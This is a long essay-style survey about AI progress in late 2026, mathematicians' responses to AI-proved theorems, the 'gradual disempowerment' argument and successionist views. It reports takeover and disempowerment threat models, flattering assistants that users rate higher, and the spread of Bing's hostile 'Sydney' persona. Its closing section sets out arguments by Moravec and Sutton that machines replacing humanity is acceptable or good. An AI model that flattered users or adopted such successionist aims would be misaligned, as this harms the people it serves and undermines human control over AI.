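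They reject the choice between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending things as they are. They think AI is transformative, will keep improving quickly, and may even automate much of AI research. But they expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how slowly people and organisations change than on what the machines can do. They want governments to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand harm, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

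Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put people back into the story, as Schwarz wanted, without having to claim that the machines are unimpressive. But their proposal depends on society surviving its mistakes. Better hospitals and stronger computer security would help against an epidemic or a wave of cyberattacks, but nobody would recover from the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. A reader who finds that outcome at all likely will want a treaty as well.

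AI's progress also changes Schwarz's own case. In *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, she argued partly from the machines' failures, such as a vision program that hackers fooled into mistaking a turtle for a rifle. That argument weakens as AI makes fewer such mistakes. But her argument about atrophy becomes stronger, because people have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, and so they get less practice.

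### What people expect

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on who makes them and how they define it. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally estimated a 65 per cent chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much more demanding standard, AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming that this happens during the century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

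Much of the gap between these dates could come from the word "every", since a single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the second milestone. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the most impressive proofs of the autumn.

Anthropic compared its staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the employees who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Employees know more about what is coming, but they also have good reasons to believe in their company, and the survey cannot show which explains their higher expectations. Silicon Valley has told stories of miracles since before 2019, but most Americans were still unconvinced when Anthropic surveyed them in August 2026.

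The treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests came nine years after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb hit a Japanese fishing boat in 1954 and set off protests around the world. If Legg's dates are right, campaigners for a treaty banning superintelligence may have much less time than that, unless superintelligence comes long after minimal AGI.

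## Mathematicians in 2026: a profession outperformed

Most people can still only guess how they would feel if a machine became better than them at the work they are most admired for, but mathematicians found out in the autumn of 2026. They are far better witnesses than T. at the exhibition, because they understand what the machines did and many have written down how they felt.

### What the machines proved

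On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases and carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October the company released results on 372 more open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. One of the results went part of the way to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a human who did this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the field's highest honour (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, The Straits Times, 2026).

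Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Prime numbers become rarer as one counts higher, and the hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, strictly limits how far their number can stray from a simple estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

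The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it came to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

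AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP from Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 23 November. The determinant and the permanent are similar formulas that turn a square table of numbers into a single number. A computer can calculate the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. The proofs show that the permanent cannot be calculated this efficiently, because the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the result "for now" the most important of the year in his field.

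By 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Some mathematicians presumably use AI without disclosing it.

### Grief, and very little shame

Grief is easy to find in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of short responses that the mathematics website Proofs and Prompts began two days after the October release. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, wrote that the list of solved problems included every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public, even in a grant proposal. He had expected a few of them, "But not all of them. Not all at once." Nicholas Williams wrote that the ability to solve problems had set mathematicians apart, and that the end of this era was sad for those who enjoy it. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that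 bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

Anders would have looked for shame. Scott Aaronson is a good test case because in November an AI proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that he and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) lists four feelings but does not mention shame. He was satisfied that he had been right, awestruck, disappointed that people had not proved it first, and fatigued by the endless wonders.

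Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had more reason for it. She had worked towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he had known her, and then OpenAI's model proved it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson recalls that their nine-year-old son told her she had been "cooked" by a robot. That night she texted Aaronson that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI. She called its central construction "some alien craziness" and thought there might still be a more natural proof, but she also expected to learn a lot from AI. Moshkovitz was judging the machine by the standards of good mathematics, whereas T. supposedly judged himself by the standards of the machine.

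Both of them took some pride in having believed true conjectures. Roman Sauer found that two of OpenAI's solutions, to very different problems, relied on a trick he had used for years. Anders had argued that most people cannot be proud of machines they did not make, but mathematicians are a partial exception, since the models learned from their papers. That same fact made Henry Wilton angry at OpenAI, rather than at the machine or himself. He wrote that the models had learned to reason by copying work mathematicians had given away, and that anyone who wanted to destroy their community could hardly do better than OpenAI's release.

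Some colleagues seemed indifferent. Xiaolei Wu, who saw nearly all the major open problems in group theory on the list, noticed people still insisting that the problems solved in their own fields had been unimportant, and added, "I guess I had already passed that stage." Here indifference looks like a defence. It seems more genuine in Aaronson's son, who was not surprised by the Riemann proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) suggests that people may need to have come of age in the "human math era" to be surprised. If so, the next generation may feel neither grief nor shame, just as nobody today is ashamed before a pocket calculator.

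These statements are public and mostly signed, so they are a poor place to look for shame. A mathematician who felt worthless would probably not tell a website. But we cannot treat silence about shame as evidence for Anders either, and many people were willing to admit to loss, disorientation and fear for their profession.

Jacob Tsimerman loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). He received a Fields Medal in July and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. "What a dick move," a professor told Coda Story. Tsimerman has written at length about his fear that AI could kill everyone, so although his move may look like what Anders called deserting to the machines, he can hardly have joined simply because he admired them.

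### "Only a tool and proxy"

In the best-known response, 25 Fields Medallists give a different account of what mathematical work is for. They published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) on 11 September, and more than 7,000 people had signed it a week later. The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

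The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, so a solution was a reliable sign that somebody had understood something. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. An AI can now supply the solution without that understanding or discussion. The medallists fear that if companies produce such solutions faster and faster, they may use up the problems that students and researchers would have learned from.

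Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, gives an example of such learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He failed, but discovered that if you take the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and so on, you eventually reach a constant. When a teacher covered the topic years later, Gowers understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

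*After Math*, by the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026), makes the medallists' distinction more exact. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that people can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because no one could write an enormous one without first having the ideas. The paper is about Navier–Stokes, but the Riemann proof illustrates its point better, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but nobody can yet explain why.

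Gowers agreed with much of the letter but would not sign it. He says that some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do it. He is closer to the second group, and he did not want to tell so many colleagues that their temperament was wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He notes that mathematicians have already accepted proofs by computer, and human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. He is right that standards change, but somebody understood the strategy behind both of those kinds of proof.

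Mathematicians also disagree about credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June, reserves it for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Anders accused T. of giving machines an honour that belonged to people. The Leiden rule prevents that on the title page, but it can also give people honour they did not earn. On the day of the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three had checked, simplified and clarified the argument. If the medallists are right about what mathematics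 is for, that work was the more valuable part, and the three deserve to be called the authors.

### Go and chess were first

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes work, compared it to Garry Kasparov's defeat by the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Games are useful precedents because people have had years to get used to losing to machines.

In March 2016 the South Korean champion Lee Sedol lost four of five games of Go to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. After the third game he apologised for disappointing people and said he had felt powerless, but added that Lee Sedol had lost, not humankind. This comes closer to shame than anything the mathematicians wrote, though he apologised to the spectators, not to the program. When he retired in November 2019, at 36, he told the news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot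 be defeated". He had also quarrelled with the Korean players' association, so AlphaGo may not have been his only reason for retiring.

Most professionals kept playing and studied the programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a Go program to rate 5.8 million professional moves made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also experimented more, using new strategies in 63 per cent of games in 2015 and 88 per cent in 2018. Chess has meanwhile become more popular than ever, even though a program on a phone can beat any player. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022.

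As chess shows, people can accept that a machine is better than they are at an activity and still enjoy it, improve at it and admire its champions. Anders did not expect this. But mathematics differs from chess, because people play chess for the contest and spectators want to watch human beings, while an engineer who uses a theorem doesn't care who proved it. De Toffoli and Duede reject the comparison for a related reason. They say that telling mathematicians to "keep playing" concedes too much, because mathematics also aims at new concepts, theories and questions.

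Learning from the machine is harder in mathematics too. A Go player can try a surprising move the same evening, whereas a 17-million-line proof may take years to understand. But four researchers at MIT and Stanford wrote an exposition of the proof of Aaronson's conjecture for human readers within days of its announcement.

### Experiments on being outperformed

Psychologists have looked for similar effects in more typical people than mathematicians and champions, but they have mostly studied people who use AI rather than people who have been outperformed by it.

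In four experiments with more than 3,500 people, Suqing Wu and colleagues (2025) had some participants do a task such as writing an email with ChatGPT and then a different task alone. Their work with the AI was better, but when they moved on to the second task, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. People who worked alone throughout changed little. The second task may simply have felt laborious after the first. These are real drawbacks, but participants were reporting how interesting they found the work, not how highly they thought of themselves.

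Daniela Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school entrance test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without help, but overestimated their scores by about four points. They seem to have taken credit for the machine's ability, which is closer to vanity than to shame. The more confident participants in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments may have done the same.

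In experiments with 4,439 people, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025) found that those who imagined using AI at work expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to admit to using it. Observers did judge AI users more harshly. The participants therefore had an ordinary reason to hide their AI use from other people, whereas Anders thought that people hide the shame they feel before machines.

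An older result is even harder to reconcile with his theory. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019) asked people whether a dismissed worker's replacement should be a human or a robot. When somebody else was losing the job, 62 per cent preferred a human, but only 37 per cent did when they imagined losing their own. Being replaced by a robot seems to threaten people's self-worth less, probably because they don't compare themselves with it as they would with a colleague.

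The experiments suggest that being worse than a machine is not enough to make most people ashamed. But none of these participants had spent twenty years on one problem, so the results do not show how Moshkovitz or Duminil-Copin are likely to feel.

### Insight or consolation

Anders expected people to adopt the machine's standard and condemn themselves by it. The medallists publicly rejected that standard within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement. But mathematicians themselves had set the standard of solving hard problems, and they had awarded prizes, jobs and Fields Medals by it long before a machine could meet it. Rejecting it just after a machine outperformed them looks suspicious, because they may be consoling themselves.

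People in general redefine what it means to be human so that it excludes machines. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found that participants who read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human than other participants did.

History supports the medallists, whose view predates September 2026, although Gowers shows that it was never the only one. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied because the proof relied on checking a huge number of cases and did not show why the result was true. No computer threatened their careers at the time. In 1994 the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that the real question was how mathematicians advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems.

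Part of the refusal is still consolation. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a report that the British Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published in October, which lists providing key ideas among the human tasks that "will remain essential". Less than a month after the report, Khanna and his colleagues posted a paper whose key ideas came from an AI. Explaining may not remain a human task either. When Moshkovitz got lost in the Unique Games proof, she asked OpenAI's model, and it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Anyone who bases the worth of mathematicians on what machines cannot do yet will have to keep changing their reason for valuing them.

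The medallists have a better argument if understanding is the goal itself and not just the next task on the list. A machine can explain a theorem to a student, but it cannot understand it for her any more than it can exercise for her, so in that sense no machine can outperform her. Anders's theory leaves too little room for this insight, because he assumed that people outperformed by their machines would have no standard of their own to fall back on. But the insight does not prove that the world needs professional mathematicians. In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compares their position with that of libraries. People who searched the shelves for one book often found a better one beside it, yet hardly anyone went back to the shelves once they could look things up online.

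Anders was right that losing to a machine can hurt more than a person's income. Williams and Duminil-Copin were mourning part of what had made them mathematicians. But Anders did not foresee how well people outperformed by machines could serve as witnesses. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to warn about the speed of AI development. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) explains that mathematicians can see that speed very clearly and independently of the AI companies. The Fellows used their own experience as evidence, which they would hardly have done if they were ashamed of it.

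Mathematicians could also act on their claim to value understanding by hiring and crediting people for it. After mathematicians announced the classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, in 1983, many of them lost interest in the subject, although deep questions remained. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, concludes from this that departments should hire people who revisit solved problems to find out why the answers are true. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly wants an illuminating new explanation to earn the kind of academic credit that a new proof used to earn. If departments keep hiring by the number of theorems proved, they will be using a standard by which machines already outperform mathematicians.

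## When people are no longer needed: the argument from gradual disempowerment

Machines now prove theorems better than mathematicians do, but mathematicians still have salaries, students and votes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if machines outperformed people at nearly everything, so that employers, governments and audiences no longer needed people. It argues that people would lose their influence over society, and possibly their lives, even if no machine were hostile or tried to seize power. This is the most developed argument so far that obsolescence itself is dangerous.

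### From unneeded to powerless

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's work, attention and consent, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, skilled and willing. A woman can buy coffee because farmers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. About 60 per cent of American GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence matters more than deliberate choices, and that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

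Competition would end the economy's dependence on people. A company that keeps people in jobs AI can do more cheaply will lose customers to one that doesn't. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes people easier to replace. Once wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the worse one, companies run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities.

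Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human believers to spread, and this limited the harm an idea could do. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, have dwindled from several thousand members to a handful. AI could spread an idea even if it harmed everyone who held it. As a small early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

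States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted productive workers and willing recruits. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to shoot. On 9 October 1989 the East German forces assembled in Leipzig let about 70,000 demonstrators march past, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would not have to rely on people who might refuse orders.

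Using one of these systems to repair another may not work. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer depend on them. The companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on media that make the change seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that each system would weaken people's influence over the others, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

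### A budget without workers

An invented example shows how a government's incentives could change. The figures are an illustration and describe no real country. Suppose a government raises 100 billion crowns a year, 60 billion from taxes on wages and 40 billion from taxes on company profits. After twenty years of automation it still raises 100 billion, but wages bring in only 10 billion and profits 90 billion. If tax receipts rise and fall in proportion to wages and profits, the treasury's sums look like this:

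| | Wages bring in 60 billion | Wages bring in 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Training that costs 2 billion and raises wages by 5% | Gains 1 billion | Loses 1.5 billion |
| Power lines for companies that cost 2 billion and raise profits by 5% | Breaks even | Gains 2.5 billion |
| Wage tax lost in a month-long general strike | 5 billion | 0.8 billion |

A finance minister who cares only about the budget would now cancel the training, build the power lines and wait out the strike. But the government could lose as many votes as before by cancelling the training. Courts can still overrule the minister, and human police officers can still refuse orders. If automation had doubled total revenue, the government could also afford the training more easily, although it would still lose money on it.

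The closest real comparison is what political scientists call a rentier state, a country whose government lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that such governments have little reason to invest in ordinary people. It points to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth but is home to about one in six of the people living in extreme poverty in sub-Saharan Africa.

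Other cases are more encouraging. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In 2011, as uprisings spread through neighbouring countries, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits. He had reason to fear his subjects' anger even though he did not need their taxes. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) examined data since 1800 and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took over revenue that foreign companies had been keeping.

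Revenue, then, seems to be one influence among several, and rich democracies would enter the age of AI more like Norway than like the Congo. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because the country still needed Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and officials, and AI might replace them too.

The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use and urges governments to start before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Starting early is sensible, but a tax on AI also moves the budget towards the right-hand column of the table. Giving citizens shares in AI companies would avoid some of this, because citizens would have an income the government did not have to renew every year.

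### Compliance or competition

Anders also expected machines to replace people without violence. He thought people would comply because they feel ashamed in front of machines and obliged to make whatever can be made.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't assume that people feel shame or a duty to build. In their account, a manager may like her staff and distrust her AI system, but she still dismisses the staff because a competitor has dismissed his and will take her customers if she doesn't. Their argument includes the competition and profit that Dawsey found missing in Anders. It also explains how technical change could direct history even though people make all the decisions.

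The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Anders is right, people should hand decisions to machines even without competition, as in a monopoly or a family. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people should do it first where competition is fiercest, and an agreement among competitors should slow it down. There are probably cases of both. The telephone company that replaced Maria was saving money, but no competitor forced Claude's users to send their partners messages Claude had written. Incentives also explain the pressure to hand over decisions better than they explain why people would give in to it. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the argument, expects people to voluntarily give AI more and more power, which is close to what Anders feared.

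El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite Anders directly. They expect that if AI displaces humanity, it will do so gradually and without violence, but they say they do not know how. Their main argument is that an AI with an IQ of 1,000 would have a million times human problem-solving ability, so people would make up 0.0001 per cent of the total and become irrelevant.

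This is a weak argument. IQ compares people with one another, and a score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, which is meaningless in any human population. Having a small share of total ability doesn't make people irrelevant either. Computers already do nearly all the world's arithmetic, and people haven't lost the right to vote as a result. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane mention Anders once, for the idea that the products of human power now surpass human beings, which restates his thesis without giving a reason to believe it. Kulveit and colleagues never mention him, but they explain much more about how people could become obsolete.

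### Would human work keep its value?

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a standard reason to doubt that people could become useless. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Likewise, even if AI could do everything better than people, computing power would be scarce, so it would make sense to leave some work to people.

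Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, accepts that people would keep earning wages but shows how little this protects them. He assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows too. If some of that work depended on people alone, their limited labor would hold back growth, so AI eventually takes part in all of it. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have a computer do it.

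Let *H* be the computing power needed to replace all human work, and *Q* the computing power the economy has. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of total income can be at most *H* / (*Q* + *H*). If *H* and *Q* are both 100, workers receive at most half of total income. If *Q* then grows to 9,900, they receive at most 1 per cent, even if their wages have not fallen.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market could not pay them less. He admits that this fails if they also need another scarce resource, such as land, because they would have to bid for it against the AI economy, but he thinks AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would be outbid, and whether people would go hungry depends largely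 on who is right.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents another model, in which labour income depends on the range of tasks that still require people, multiplied by how productive AI and capital make people at those tasks. If the range halves while productivity at the remaining tasks doubles, labour income stays the same. Labour income therefore need not disappear even as automation becomes nearly complete.

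Comparative advantage therefore protects people's wages better than their influence. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in his imagined future "we would not be missed". People in that position might live well, but they could not gain anything by striking.

### Owners and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson thinks the argument is too focused on wages. People own the companies, so they receive all the income if AIs earn nothing, and voters can tax whatever AIs do earn. Owners can also have AI invest their money, so they don't need to understand the new economy to keep their share of it. Davidson grants that most people own little, and he expects wealth and power to become much more concentrated. But he can't see how the leaders of a few countries and AI companies would lose control of machines that do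 what they are told. He guesses that such a loss of control is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

Kulveit answered in a comment under the post that legal ownership can become a formality. British officials still collect taxes for "His Majesty's Revenue and Customs", but the king no longer decides how to spend the money. Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. English landowners are a better example for Kulveit, because they kept their estates during the industrial revolution but lost much of their power to manufacturers.

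Davidson's argument is stronger, since a small group with everything to lose would probably notice and act. But his conclusion should not reassure most readers, because a person with no job and no shares would have about as little say if a few hundred owners ran the world as if nobody did.

Her vote would be her main protection, because it doesn't depend on what she earns. In a comment on Kulveit's post *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a reader asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Pensioners are the obvious example, and in many countries politicians hardly dare to cut their benefits. Another reader replied that workers care about people who cannot work. Pensioners also have working children who would object, and workers expect to grow old themselves. If nearly everyone lived like a pensioner, far fewer workers would be left to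 take their side, and they would depend much more on the vote. The vote would protect them only as long as the people who command the police and the army accepted election results.

### Whose AI?

AI could also help people protect their interests. Davidson imagines each citizen having a truthful assistant that warns her when a policy would harm her and represents her in politics. He thinks handing decisions to AI is not always a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-behaved AI might serve them better than they serve themselves.

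Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the state as an institution, politicians would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, he adds that people who count on a loyal superhuman AI should explain how they would get one. Companies and governments will build it under the same pressures the argument describes.

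Davidson tried to make the strongest case against his own view and found it "more convincing than I expected". In his story, about 20 companies compete to sell the most advanced AI. Customers prefer assistants that flatter them and justify what they are already doing, so companies stop selling assistants that tell them unwelcome truths. Leaders buy the flattering kind too, and nobody hears the warning. There is some evidence that customers prefer flattery, since Claude's users gave higher ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their judgment. Davidson still doubts the rest of the story, because an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions they can't check.

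A truthful assistant would deal with much of the danger if people could choose it freely, afford it and switch it off. But it could only tell a citizen what was in her interest, and she would still need some way to make others take notice.

### Time to object

If disempowerment happens slowly, people should have time to respond. Davidson thinks they will understand the problem better once it begins, so working on it now is less urgent than working to prevent a sudden takeover. Institutions do change slowly, and many companies have been slow to adopt AI.

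In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. But people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, the expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval before it arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity", though he doesn't claim that it would end well.

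His criticism is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and international agreements, but they mostly treat resistance as something that competition will wear down. Hollywood's screenwriters won their rule about AI by striking, and nothing in the argument shows that others must fail. But the writers won while studios still needed them. Slow change helps people only if they act early, because by the time the harm is obvious, employers may no longer need the work that a profession could withhold.

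Slow institutions may also lose the ability to act. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a chain in which officials come to see human judgment as too slow and delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills that work required, which makes the next delegation harder to resist. The Polish doctors who found fewer growths without their AI may be an early case of this loss of skill.

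### What would count as evidence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring labour's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how complicated laws have become. These figures would show how far AI had replaced people, but not whether people had lost influence as a result. To test whether replacement reduces people's influence, researchers would have to compare places where employers and governments need people less with places where they still need them.

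| Observation | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income falls | Schools, health care and civil rights decline, even though the country is richer | Voters win a lasting share of the new wealth |
| AI does a profession's work | Its strikes and protests stop getting results | It keeps winning concessions |
| An AI system makes unpopular decisions | Officials cannot overrule it, or no longer try | Officials overrule it and the decision stands |
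| Competitors agree to limit AI | Members cheat until the agreement collapses | The agreement lasts for years |

The last row also helps distinguish the argument from Anders's. If members kept to an agreement and people still handed their decisions to machines, competition would not be the main cause.

Any such test needs an accurate measure of how well institutions serve people today. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* argues that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate this. If so, a government that ignores its citizens in 2035 may have ignored them in 2015 too, and AI would not be to blame. But people would also have weaker institutions to defend themselves with.

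The employment figures of late 2026 do not show whether the argument is right, because most employers still need people. By the time labour's share of income had fallen far enough to give a clear result, it might be too late to act on it. A ministry could learn something sooner by taking a task back from its AI for a month each year, much as hospitals regularly test their emergency generators. If the staff could no longer do the task, the ministry would find out while there were still people who could teach them.

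## Researchers who welcome machine successors: can a human being be obsolete?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could lose their place in the world even though nobody wants this to happen. Some AI researchers think people should be willing to give up that place. Critics call this view successionism. It holds that it would be acceptable or even good for more capable machines to replace humanity. A successionist could agree with Anders that people are falling behind their products and still ask why that is bad.

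### From horses and dogs to "mind children"

The idea of machine successors is nearly as old as Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, the English writer Samuel Butler wrote that we are "ourselves creating our own successors". He predicted that we would become to machines what horses and dogs are to us, and that machines would treat us kindly as long as they needed us to feed and repair them. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace his later doubts. By 1872, in his novel *Erewhon*, he feared that machines were living off people like parasites and that the human body might waste away. But the 1863 letter had already ended by urging people to destroy every machine, so Butler did not welcome the successors he predicted.

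The physicist J. D. Bernal was more hopeful. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he imagined people replacing their bodies with machinery until only their brains remained, wired to one another. Those who preferred to keep their bodies might live in a human zoo, so well run that they would not notice they were in one.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose idea of copying minds was discussed earlier with the case of the dying patient, went further and wrote about humanity as though it were an employee. In *Mind Children* (1988) he predicted that human DNA would find itself out of a job. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, this kind of successionist thinks our genes have "finally outsmarted themselves" and welcomes a world in which "the children of our minds" flourish. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec advised people to give these children every advantage and "to bow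 out when we can no longer contribute", though he hoped that tame machines would pay for a comfortable retirement first.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable:

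1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but they do not prove that succession is inevitable. States without a common ruler have agreed to give up profitable technologies, as they did in 1987 with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. And greater intelligence does not usually put someone in charge of a country, at least among humans.

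The four steps also leave open whether succession would be good. Sutton argues that it would be by setting aside his human viewpoint and taking "the point of view of the universe". Dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work. Now people are designing minds, which will design other minds, and Sutton thinks we should be proud of starting this. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them. He considers the current situation "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect, and he warns against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first.

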